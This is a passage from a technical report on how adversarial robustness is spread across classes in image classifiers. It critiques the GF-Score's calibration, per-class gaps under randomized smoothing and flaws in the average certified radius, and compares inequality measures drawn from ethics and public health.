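Li and colleagues set the temperature using attack results, which Shah and colleagues see as a weakness in a method meant to avoid attacks. Shah and colleagues instead calculate the scores of all the models at many temperatures between 0.01 and 10 and choose the temperature at which the ranking by score best matches the ranking by clean accuracy. This takes little time because they can store each network's outputs and rescale them without running the network again.

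The method assumes that more robust models also tend to have higher clean accuracy. Shah and colleagues attribute this relationship to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues, which they also cite in their introduction for a tension between robustness and accuracy. Both patterns can occur, since adversarial training lowers clean accuracy while better networks and more data can raise both measures. Shah and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail across very different designs. It would certainly fail if the set of models included ordinary networks, which have high clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

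For CIFAR-10, the procedure selects a temperature of 2.70. Shah and colleagues report that this raises the correlation with RobustBench from 0.662 to 0.871, but their published scores don't support the second figure. Calculating the correlation from their full table gives 0.662 for the uncalibrated scores, exactly as reported, and only about 0.52 for the calibrated ones. By this calculation, calibration made the ranking worse. A few of the models show why:

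| Model | Robust accuracy | Score at temperature 1 | Score at temperature 2.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.32% | 0.465 | 0.330 |
| Rebuffi_28_ddpm | 78.80% | 0.352 | 0.255 |
| Gowal2020 | 74.50% | 0.111 | 0.207 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.91% | 0.488 | 0.304 |
| Rony2019 | 66.44% | 0.222 | 0.324 |

Rony2019 has the second-lowest robust accuracy of the 17 models but the fourth-highest calibrated score. Either the scores in the table or the reported correlation must be wrong.

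For ImageNet, the selected temperature is 0.10, and the correlation rises from 0.900 to 1.000. This is a very small improvement, because with five models a correlation of 0.900 means that only one neighbouring pair is out of order. That pair is Salman_R50 and Engstrom2019, whose uncalibrated scores are 0.444 and 0.446, so calibration only had to reverse a difference of 0.002.

A softmax temperature of 0.10 also moves the scores towards a multiple of clean accuracy. The score of Salman_R18 rises from 0.280 to 0.575 although the network is the same. The perfect correlation may therefore show little more than that clean accuracy ranks these five models correctly. To show that the GREAT Score adds information, Shah and colleagues would need to compare it with a ranking by clean accuracy alone, which their table of correlations omits. RobustBench also ranks these models under L∞ attacks, the kind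 they were trained to resist, so the result can't confirm a claim about L2 distances.

Shah and colleagues prove a valid guarantee about the sampling error in the class scores, but even a precise score estimates an average confidence margin, not a certified distance. With 1,000 pictures per class, there is at least a 95% chance that all ten measured scores are within 0.069 of the values that an unlimited supply of similar pictures would give. The limit on the error in the range is twice as large, about 0.14, which is more than the entire range of Wu2020. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors are probably much smaller.

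### Remaining uses

Class scores can be useful without a certificate. For example, the ImageNet classes that score 0.000 are real failures, but the scores are not evidence of any particular weakness to attacks.

Class scores can also suggest where to look for weak robustness within one model. For cats in CIFAR-10 and faces with glasses in DeepFace, attacks revealed the same weakness that the scores indicated. The evidence about robustness in both cases comes from the attacks, but the scores take little compute and can be used to decide which classes to attack first.

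Comparisons between models are much less reliable, because networks differ in the scale of their outputs. Every class in Augustin2020 scores higher than the best class in Wu2020, but RobustBench gives Augustin2020 a slightly lower robust accuracy (72.91% against 73.66%), so the scores are not comparable distances. For the same reason, a minimum class score is a poor condition for approving a model. A company that uses softmax could raise its scores by lowering the temperature, without making any class more robust.

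An auditor who uses the scores for screening should calculate the class profile at several temperatures. If the same classes come last each time, the result at least doesn't depend on an arbitrary setting, and those classes are good candidates for a stronger test.

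## What randomized smoothing shows class by class

Class scores from randomized smoothing rest on valid certificates, unlike those of the GF-Score. Researchers who split certified accuracy by class have found large gaps. For example, in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025), Jin and colleagues certified 60.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, but only 32% of those in the worst class.

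### How noise shrinks a class

Part of the gap comes from smoothing itself. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy pictures, smoothed the networks with the same noise level and measured their accuracy on each class. In the last column, mislabelled pictures count as having a radius of zero.

| Noise level (σ) | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy | Mean radius, correctly labelled pictures | Mean radius, all pictures |
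|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

As the noise level rises from 0.12 to 1.00, the mean certified radius of correctly classified images triples, but the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes doubles from about 26 to 52 percentage points. Accuracy on cats falls from 67% to 22%.

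These are accuracies of the smoothed classifier on unaltered pictures, not certified accuracies. They set an upper limit on certified accuracy, because a misclassified picture can't count towards it. So at a noise level of 1.00, the certified accuracy of the worst class can't exceed about 21% at any radius.

Mohapatra and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of each class's decision region, the set of inputs the network gives that label. A picture keeps its label after smoothing only if enough of the noisy copies around it fall inside the region. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14. If a class's region were a ball with a radius of 10, practically every noisy copy of the picture at its centre would land outside, and the smoothed classifier would no longer predict that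 class.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, with c classes in d dimensions, a class whose decision region is a ball of radius R loses that region whenever the noise level σ exceeds R√(c/d). The region can vanish at a lower σ. For two classes and a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, the theorem gives a threshold of 0.2, but the ball vanishes at 0.141.

Regions that extend to infinity can shrink too, if they have corners. Smoothing doesn't move a flat boundary, since a picture on it has half of its noisy copies on each side. At a right-angled corner in two dimensions, only a quarter of the copies fall inside the region. With two classes, the new boundary runs through the points where the share is one half. On the diagonal, at a distance t from both edges, this means

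Φ(t/σ)² = 1/2,

so t = 0.545σ. The corner has retreated by 0.77σ, and the other class has gained the space. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that cones in higher dimensions also retreat in proportion to the noise level. For CIFAR-10, the proof covers every cone whose sides make an angle of less than 83.2° with its axis, which includes cones that are almost flat.

This would explain the results for cats if similar classes border their region on many sides. But Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure the regions of trained networks, and the ball is a poor model of them. Their theorem rules out any certificate at noise levels of 0.708 or more for a class whose region lies entirely within the range of valid pixel values. Yet Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, certified 51.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a noise level of 1.00. Each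 class makes up a tenth of the test set, so at least six classes had certified pictures, and the regions of those classes must extend well beyond the valid range.

Training on noisy images reduces the gap but does not remove it. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, accuracy was 100% on one class and 0% on another at a noise level of only 0.12. At 0.50, accuracy was 0% on more than three-quarters of the classes. These networks probably give almost any noisy image the same label, so this result is weak evidence about the shape of the regions.

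Training on ten noisy copies of each picture instead of one raised the lowest class accuracy from 46% to 51% at a noise level of 0.50 and from 22% to 28% at 1.00, without reducing accuracy on the best class. With 50 copies, the lowest class accuracy fell to 0% at 0.50 and 3% at 1.00. Mohapatra and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeper problem with noise training. The drop could also come from a failed training run, because more copies should only make the estimate of the loss more precise.

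### Varying the noise between pictures

If too much noise erases some classes, one remedy is to use less noise near their boundaries. The noise level can depend on the picture, but not on its true class, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier methods that varied the noise by picture lacked valid certificates. The standard proof assumes that the noise level stays the same, but an attacker who alters a picture also alters its noise level.

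They also proved that a certificate is valid only if the noise level changes very slowly between nearby pictures. For example, if a CIFAR-10 picture has a noise level of 0.50 and a vote share of 0.999, its certificate can't extend to a nearby picture with a noise level below about 0.48. For ImageNet, the limit is about 0.497.

The reason is again the length of the noise. For CIFAR-10, it is about 55σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. A 5% change in the noise level therefore shifts the length by almost four standard deviations, so the two clouds of noisy copies hardly overlap. We can then infer almost nothing about the votes in one cloud from the votes in the other. Súkeník and colleagues designed a version that works within these limits. It eased some of the problems of ordinary smoothing, but they conclude that it still needs improvement.

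### The average certified radius

For several years, researchers judged smoothing methods largely by the average certified radius, the last column of the table above. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024. Ten of them customised the network and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those based the claim on the average radius alone.

Sun and colleagues prove that even a useless classifier, one that always gives the same answer, can have an arbitrarily large average radius. In their proof, all noisy copies of a picture get the same label, such as "truck", so the true vote share is 1. The lower limit on the share after N copies is 0.001^(1/N), which approaches 1 as N grows, so the radius grows without bound.

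The problem also arises with the usual 100,000 noisy copies. The constant classifier then gives every truck a radius of 3.8σ and every other picture a radius of zero, so its average radius over ten equally sized classes is 0.38σ. At a noise level of 3.00 that is 1.14, compared with 0.32 for the trained networks of Mohapatra and colleagues. The constant classifier has a higher average radius than those networks at noise levels of 1.50 and above, although its accuracy is 0% in nine classes.

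The number of copies can also change which classifier ranks first. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier on two equal classes with one that labels every picture correctly with a vote share of 0.9. At a noise level of 1, the average radii are:

| Noisy copies per picture | Constant classifier | Correct classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

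Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always stays ahead. The correct classifier can never exceed 1.28, the radius for a share of 0.9.

The average radius also rises when pictures that are already safe become safer. Raising the correct label's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. A picture whose correct label gets less than half of the votes adds nothing, so neglecting it in training doesn't lower the average.

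Training methods with a high average radius tend to neglect hard pictures. Sun and colleagues compared plain noise training with CAT-RS, which had the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 among the earlier methods they tested. The average easy picture had less than half as much influence on the network's weights as the average hard one in noise training, but more than four times as much in CAT-RS.

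Sun and colleagues then designed a method that favours easy pictures openly. It discards the hard ones partway through training, shows the easiest ones more often and searches for noise that fools the network on them. The results for a noise level of 0.50 are:

| Training method | Average radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
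| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Favouring easy pictures | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The new method has the highest average radius but the lowest certified accuracy at radius zero. The gains at large radii are real, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but fewer pictures have any certified protection. The paper doesn't split these figures by class. Since hard pictures are very unevenly spread across the CIFAR-10 classes, weak classes probably account for much of the loss.

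Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius, together with the distribution of vote shares. More recent papers report certified accuracy at set radii. For instance, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives the share of pictures that a CIFAR-10 model labels correctly with a radius above each of several thresholds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still analyses the average radius, alongside certified accuracy.

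Certified accuracy limits the score of a classifier that always predicts the same class only when the classes are balanced. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that predicting the majority class earns a high score only if the predictions are also correct and certified, but on unbalanced data they can be. If most network traffic were harmless, a classifier that called all of it harmless would score well and miss every intrusion. Splitting Sun and colleagues' vote-share distribution by class would reveal this failure and give each class's certified accuracy at every radius.

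### Certified accuracy in the worst class

Jin and colleagues report the certified accuracy of the worst CIFAR-10 class for two standard ways of training a smoothed classifier. The first, from Cohen and colleagues, trains the network on images with added noise. The second, SmoothAdv, adapts adversarial training to smoothing. It searches for a perturbation of an image that fools the network on average over several noisy copies, then trains on the perturbed image.

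At a noise level of 0.50 and a radius of 0.5, SmoothAdv raised overall certified accuracy from 41.4% to 45.4%, while the worst class fell from 14% to 12%. The average of the other nine classes rose from 44.4% to 49.1%. Each class had only 50 test images, so the worst class's drop amounts to one image. At noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 and small radii, the worst class mostly improved or stayed the same under SmoothAdv.

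*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the same two methods on classes that ordinary networks often misclassify. In each row, the noise level equals the radius.

| Class | Radius | Certified, noise training | Certified, SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.25 | 40.7% | 42.8% |
| Cats | 0.5 | 22.3% | 27.1% |
| Birds and deer | 0.25 | 58.8% | 52.5% |
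| Birds and deer | 0.5 | 29.3% | 30.2% |

SmoothAdv therefore doesn't consistently harm weak classes. The gap between classes is much better established. With noise training at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy for cats is about 20 points below the overall figure that Jin et al. and Sun et al. measured in the same setting.

Part of this gap may come from the standard, simplified radius formula, which can understate the radius when several rival classes share the remaining votes. Xin and colleagues also estimate each rival's votes separately and use whichever radius is larger. For cats after noise training, the standard radius was larger for only 22.1% of pictures, so cats would look somewhat weaker under the standard formula alone. Choosing the larger of two estimates can as much as double the chance of certifying too large a radius, but that chance is normally so small that it hardly affects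 a class score.

### A penalty on the largest confusions

To improve the worst class, Jin and colleagues adapted their confusion-matrix penalty from ordinary networks to smoothed classifiers. The matrix now contains the smoothed classifier's errors, and its largest column total is still the worst class's error.

Their theorem limits this error for new pictures:

worst-class error ≤ μλ + a term for the difference between training pictures and new ones.

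λ is what the paper calls the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix for the training pictures, and μ is at most the square root of the number of classes. The theorem concerns mislabelled pictures, not certified radii. The two are related because pictures that get more votes for the correct label also have larger radii, but the evidence that the penalty improves certified accuracy comes from the experiments.

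The word "eigenvalue" is misleading because Jin and colleagues calculate λ with a singular value decomposition. This gives the largest singular value, which is the same quantity as the spectral norm in their other paper. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it. If the classifier mistook half of all cats for dogs and made no other errors, the largest singular value would be 0.5, but every eigenvalue would be 0 despite the 50% error for cats.

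The bound uses the largest singular value, λ, because no column of the matrix can be longer than λ, and the sum of a column's K entries is at most √K times the column's length. Every class's error on the training pictures is therefore at most √K × λ.

During training, the penalty adds λ to the usual loss. The decomposition also yields two vectors, u and v. A small increase in the entry for row i and column j raises λ by u_i × v_j times that increase. The penalty therefore acts most strongly on the confusions that contribute most to λ.

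At a noise level of 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, the penalty raised certified accuracy in the worst class from 32% to 42% and left overall certified accuracy at 60.0%. The average of the other nine classes fell from 63.1% to 62.0%. The worst class's gain amounts to five pictures, so its size is uncertain, but the result suggests that training can narrow the gap in certified accuracy while lowering the other classes' accuracy only slightly.

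### Protecting a chosen class

Xin and colleagues improve classes that the user selects in advance. The user fills in a cost matrix, which states how harmful it is to mistake each class for each other class. Their training method, Margin-CS, estimates the certified radius during training and penalises small radii, with a wider target range for the selected class. They compare it with methods that treat all classes alike and with a version of noise training that gives the selected class more weight. These are the CIFAR-10 results with cats as the selected class and a noise level of 0.50:

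| Training method | Overall accuracy at radius 0 | Cats certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| SmoothMix | 65.7% | 17.2% |
| MACER | 65.9% | 27.3% |
| Noise training, more weight on cats | 64.2% | 50.6% |
| Margin-CS | 67.5% | 54.8% |

The two columns use different radii, so subtracting one from the other does not give the class gap. SmoothMix and MACER both have a higher average radius than noise training in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but here one certifies fewer cats than noise training does and the other certifies more. A higher average radius therefore doesn't always mean lower certified accuracy on a weak class.

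Giving the cat class extra weight more than doubled its certified accuracy. This effect is surprisingly large, given that Xin and colleagues report that the best weight was nearly always only 1.1 times the normal one.

A high score for one class doesn't show that the gap between classes has narrowed. When Xin and colleagues made the Margin-CS penalties six times stronger, certified accuracy on cats rose from 22% to 81%, but overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. A classifier can raise its score on cats by labelling more pictures "cat", and one that labelled every picture "cat" would certify every cat. Showing that the gap had narrowed would also require certified accuracy for each of the other nine classes, and overall accuracy at radius zero is not a substitute.

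The opposite error appears in HAM10k, a medical dataset of 10,015 pictures of skin lesions, about a sixth of them malignant. A classifier that called every lesion benign would be right about 83% of the time.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Malignant lesions recognised | Malignant lesions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
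| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

All three classifiers are about as accurate as one that labels every lesion benign, and the SmoothMix classifier labels almost every lesion that way. Most of the lesions that each classifier recognises also have a certificate, so the main weakness is that the classifiers fail to recognise malignant lesions even without an attack.

### Verifiers that don't use noise

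The gap between classes also appears under deterministic verifiers, which certify the network itself without random sampling, so smoothing can't be its only cause. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a verifier that encloses all the outputs an attacker could produce in a larger but simpler set. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that set, no perturbation within the allowed size can change the label.

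They tested small networks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 2/255, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.2. They trained the baseline network for certified robustness on all classes alike. For the last column, they trained a separate network for each class, with the aim of protecting that class in particular.

| Dataset and class | Certified, all classes alike | Certified, this class protected |
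|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 0 | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| MNIST, digit 2 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 77.7% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, truck | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, dog | 42.8% | 71.1% |

The MNIST baseline certified 86.2% of all digits, but the rates for 0 and 8 differed by almost 19 points. Similar shapes seem to be part of the reason. The verifier could not rule out an attack that turns a 4 into a 9 for 10.1% of the 4s, compared with 0.9% of the 0s for an attack that turns a 0 into a 2. These figures are sound, but the true gap may be different because the enclosing set could be looser for some classes than for others.

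The robust part of Zhang and Evans's objective leaves out attacks on classes other than the protected one, so those classes may lose much of their protection. The gains in the last column therefore don't show that one network could protect every class this well. Clean accuracy did not fall much. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 31.8% for the baseline, 30.7% for the network that protects dogs and 31.6% for the one that protects trucks.

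Most current deterministic methods train with interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a range for each output. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compare such methods by average clean accuracy and average certified accuracy. They object to reporting only one configuration per method, because settings that raise one average tend to lower the other. Instead, they search for all the settings at which neither average can improve without lowering the other. They find that recent progress is smaller than earlier papers suggested, and that no method is best at every trade-off between the two. Their search could include the worst class's certified accuracy as a third objective, which would show how much of each average a developer must give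 up to raise it.

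## Whether more robust classifiers treat classes less evenly

Shah and colleagues claim that more robust models tend to have a larger range, the gap between the best and worst class scores, and their published figures confirm this. But in the same figures, models with higher overall scores also tend to have a higher worst-class score and a lower Gini coefficient, which means more equal classes. The claim therefore holds for absolute gaps between classes but not for relative ones.

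### The correlations recalculated

Shah and colleagues plot the overall score against the range. The rank correlations below, calculated for this report from their tables of results, make the same comparison for the other measures. A correlation is positive if the measure tends to rise with robustness and negative if it tends to fall.

| Models and measure of robustness | Range | Gini coefficient | Worst-class score |
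|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 models, overall score | +0.90 | −0.81 | +0.93 |
| 17 CIFAR-10 models, RobustBench accuracy | +0.60 | −0.67 | +0.74 |
| 5 ImageNet models, overall score | +0.90 | −0.90 | +0.95 |
| 5 ImageNet models, RobustBench accuracy | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.95 |

The ImageNet evidence is weak. Five models in random order would show a correlation of at least 0.90, positive or negative, about one time in 12. The worst-class scores on ImageNet are also all below 0.01, so their order means little.

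The range and the Gini coefficient give different results because only the Gini coefficient is relative to the mean. If models differed only in the scale of their scores, they would all have the same Gini coefficient, but their ranges would correlate perfectly with their means. In the CIFAR-10 models, the range grows proportionally less than the mean. It is 1.1 to 1.9 times the mean in the five models with the lowest means, but only 0.6 to 0.9 times the mean in the five with the highest.

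Two of the models show how this works:

| | Augustin2020 | Engstrom2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best class | 0.652 (automobile) | 0.258 (truck) |
| Worst class | 0.218 (cat) | 0.024 (dog) |
| Range | 0.435 | 0.234 |
| Best score divided by worst | 3.0 | about 11 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.142 | 0.327 |

Every class scores higher in Augustin2020 than in Engstrom2019. The absolute difference is smallest for cats, at 0.18, compared with 0.42 for automobiles, so the range is wider in Augustin2020. In relative terms, however, the cat score is almost six times as high as in Engstrom2019, and the automobile score is less than three times as high.

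Part of the correlation between the overall score and the range is unrelated to robustness, because both depend on how confident a network is. Gowal2020 and Augustin2020 have similar robust accuracies (74.50% and 72.91%), but their overall scores are 0.111 and 0.488. Their ranges, 0.121 and 0.435, differ by almost as large a factor. RobustBench accuracy is a better measure of robustness here because it counts correct labels under attack, regardless of confidence. Its correlation with the range is lower, at 0.60, but would be 0.78 without Augustin2020.

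Comparing models from the same research group removes some of the other differences between them. The table lists models from two such groups in order of robust accuracy.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Range | Gini | Worst-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin2020 | 72.91% | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 |
| Augustin_WRN | 76.25% | 0.385 | 0.135 | 0.242 |
| Augustin_WRN_extra | 78.79% | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 |
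| Rebuffi_R18 | 75.86% | 0.326 | 0.193 | 0.121 |
| Rebuffi_28_ddpm | 78.80% | 0.359 | 0.191 | 0.144 |
| Rebuffi_70_ddpm | 80.42% | 0.360 | 0.178 | 0.166 |
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.32% | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.283 |

In both groups, as well as in the two Gowal models and the two Sehwag models, each increase in robust accuracy comes with a lower Gini coefficient and a higher worst-class score. The range shrinks at every step among the Augustin models, grows and then shrinks among the Rebuffi models, and grows in the Gowal and Sehwag pairs. Making a network more robust therefore does not necessarily widen the range.

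These class scores are all confidence margins, not certified distances, so they can't show how actual protection is distributed across classes. But attack results can show the same reversal. When Ma and colleagues trained their smallest network against larger perturbations, the standard deviation of robust accuracy between classes rose in percentage points but fell from 0.91 to 0.50 times the average robust accuracy.

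### Absolute and relative gaps

Public health researchers have the same problem when they compare inequality between countries. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared child mortality, immunisation and maternity care between the poorest 40% and the richest 40% of the population in 43 low- and middle-income countries. It measured both the difference and the ratio between the two groups' rates, and both varied with the country's overall rate. Differences tended to be small where the overall rate was very low or very high, and large in between.

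Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an average accuracy near 0% or 100% limits the gap between classes. With ten classes of equal size, the gap between the best and worst can't reach 100 points if the average is below 10% or above 90%. An ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 0% is therefore a poor baseline, since its gap must be zero. Most robust networks have averages between 10% and 90%, where any gap from 0 to 100 points is arithmetically possible.

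Houweling and colleagues found that inequality still varied with the overall rate where these limits played no role. There were exceptions, such as Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, which had both fairly low child mortality and low ratios between poor and rich. They suggest comparing populations with similar overall rates. For example, Malawi and Peru both had skilled attendance at about 55% of births, but the gap between rich and poor was 23 points in Malawi and 60 in Peru.

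The same approach works for classifiers. Gowal2020 and Rice2020 have similar mean scores, at 0.111 and 0.117. Gowal2020's robust accuracy is almost 7 points higher, and it is also more even across classes by every measure. Its range is 0.121 against 0.200 for Rice2020, its Gini coefficient is 0.192 against 0.309, and its worst class scores 0.046 against 0.031. One pair is weak evidence, but it avoids comparing models whose scores are on very different scales.

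Relative measures have a further weakness, which is that they depend on whether one counts successes or failures. Suppose robust accuracy rises from 40% to 60% for cats and from 80% to 90% for trucks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the classes | 40 points | 30 points |
| Truck successes divided by cat successes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cat failures divided by truck failures | 3 | 4 |

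The relative gap has narrowed if we compare how often the classifier withstands an attack, but widened if we compare how often it fails. An attack used to be three times as likely to succeed on a cat as on a truck and is now four times as likely. Houweling and colleagues give a real example from Brazil, where rich women were 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have a skilled attendant at birth, but poor women were more than 20 times as likely to have none.

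The Gini coefficient has this weakness too. A class's shortfall is the distance between its score and 1.253, the highest possible score. Two classes differ by the same amount in their shortfalls as in their scores, so switching from scores to shortfalls changes only the mean in the coefficient's denominator. As models improve, the mean score rises and the mean shortfall falls. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the overall score and the Gini coefficient is −0.81 when the coefficient is calculated from scores and +0.96 when it is calculated from shortfalls. The Gini coefficient alone is therefore not enough to conclude that more robust models are fairer.

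*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* advises decision-makers to define the outcome consistently throughout a comparison. According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, reviews typically recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures of inequality. For classifiers, publishing the score for each class is simpler and lets readers calculate any of these measures.

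### What each measure values

The choice between measures also depends on what is wrong with an uneven profile, and this is partly an ethical question.

The range and the Gini coefficient measure how equal the classes' scores are, so both can be perfect even if every class scores badly. They correspond to a principle Parfit describes in *Equality and Priority* (1997), that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Other egalitarians object to inequality because of its effects on people. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (2008), O'Neill argues that it creates stigma, domination and servility, and damages self-respect. These reasons don't apply to cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, but they could apply if the classes were categories of people.

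The Gini coefficient can also hide a single failing class. If nine classes have the same score and the tenth has zero, the coefficient is only 0.10, slightly below the lowest value for any of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index in Prompt-Based Classification* (Lin, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model sorted news articles into four categories with 85% to 98% accuracy for three of them and 19% for technology news. The Gini coefficient was 0.21, well below the 0.4 that Lin treats as a sign of strong imbalance. The average absolute difference in accuracy between two categories was 42 percentage points, which shows the problem much more clearly.

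The worst-class score is based on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls's difference principle similarly permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls later denied that maximin alone could justify the principle. The rule is rational when every other option carries a grave risk, but it is no longer compelling if another option guarantees everyone an acceptable minimum.

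This distinction can change which model someone chooses. Under maximin, Gowal_extra is better than Augustin2020 because Gowal_extra's worst class scores 0.288 and Augustin2020's scores 0.218. But if 0.2 is enough protection for every class, both models pass, and someone can reasonably choose Augustin2020 for its slightly higher average. The pass mark that Shah and colleagues propose fits this second approach better than maximin, since it sets a minimum without ranking the models that meet it.

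The penalized score (FP-GREAT) subtracts part of the range from the average, but the United Nations index that inspired it works differently. As UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain, the UN multiplies each of three components (health, education and income) by 1 − A, where

A = 1 − geometric mean / ordinary mean.

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. It equals the ordinary mean if all the numbers are the same and is lower otherwise. For life expectancy in Nepal, A is 0.150, so the health component falls from 0.775 to 0.659.

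Applying this method directly to class scores would replace the mean with the geometric mean. Augustin2020's score would fall 4%, from 0.488 to 0.467, whereas the penalty lowers it by 44%. Augustin2020 would stay in second place, barely ahead of Augustin_WRN at 0.466 and Gowal_extra at 0.464. Engstrom2019, whose classes are much less equal in relative terms, would lose 19%.

The geometric mean takes every class into account and can't be negative. It also gives more weight to a gain for a weak class than to an equal gain for a strong one. This resembles Parfit's Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. However, the geometric mean is zero if any class is at zero. The UN avoids this problem for schooling by adding one year to every person's total, and ImageNet models with a class at or near zero would need a similar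 adjustment.

### Levelling down

A measure that depends only on the gaps between classes can improve because the best class gets worse. Parfit calls the same problem in ethics the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level and helps no one is in one way an improvement, which many people find absurd.

The usual reply is that equality is only one value among several. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where half are, because it contains less unfairness. But he doesn't think anyone should be blinded for that reason. He also argues that the objection depends on a doubtful assumption, that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. This assumption would rule out other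 principles that many people accept, such as that people should fare as well as they deserve.

Temkin's reply relies on unfairness between people, so it doesn't help much with classes of objects. Better protection for trucks isn't unfair to cats. If a network became easier to fool on trucks and no harder to fool on cats, its range would shrink without any benefit to users. The reply has more force when the classes are categories of people, but even then it doesn't make levelling down the right choice overall.

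The penalized score includes the average, so it might seem to avoid the objection. It doesn't at the weight Shah and colleagues use. If the best of K classes gains x and no other class changes, the mean rises by x/K and the range rises by x. The penalized score therefore changes by

x(1/K − λ).

With ten classes and λ at 0.5, this is −0.4x, so making the best class more robust lowers the penalized score. Conversely, if Augustin2020's automobile score fell from 0.652 to 0.588, the level of its truck score, its penalized score would rise from 0.271 to 0.297. The model would move from fifth place to fourth although no class had improved.

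Parfit distinguishes strong egalitarians, who think a gain for some can make an outcome worse overall even if nobody loses, from moderates, who think the gain always outweighs the inequality in such cases. The penalized score fits the moderate view only if λ is at most 1/K, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, a weight that small would make the score almost the same as the ordinary average.

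Levelling down also occurs in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise methods that make a model treat groups of people equally by lowering its performance for the groups it serves best, when that loss isn't needed to help the disadvantaged group. They propose replacing equal rates with minimum rates that a model must reach for every group. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could require a model to detect at least a set share of cancers in each group.

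A loss for a strong class isn't always levelling down in this sense. When Lin adjusted the news classifier to lower its Gini coefficient, accuracy on technology news rose from 19% to 85%, accuracy on business news fell from 97% to 85%, and average accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. If the classifier had been labelling technology articles as business news, the change that corrected those errors could also have caused the new errors on business news.

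The variance between classes also doesn't show which losses were necessary. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports that CODA had the lowest variance of the methods it compared under each of three attacks. Only the scores for each class show that most of the improvement came from weak classes doing better rather than strong classes doing worse.

A method's loss on the other classes is needless if another method protects those classes better and the worst class at least as well. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the confusion-matrix penalty did better than WAT both on the worst class and on the average of the other nine, so at least some of the loss under WAT was avoidable.

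### Whether the worst class loses

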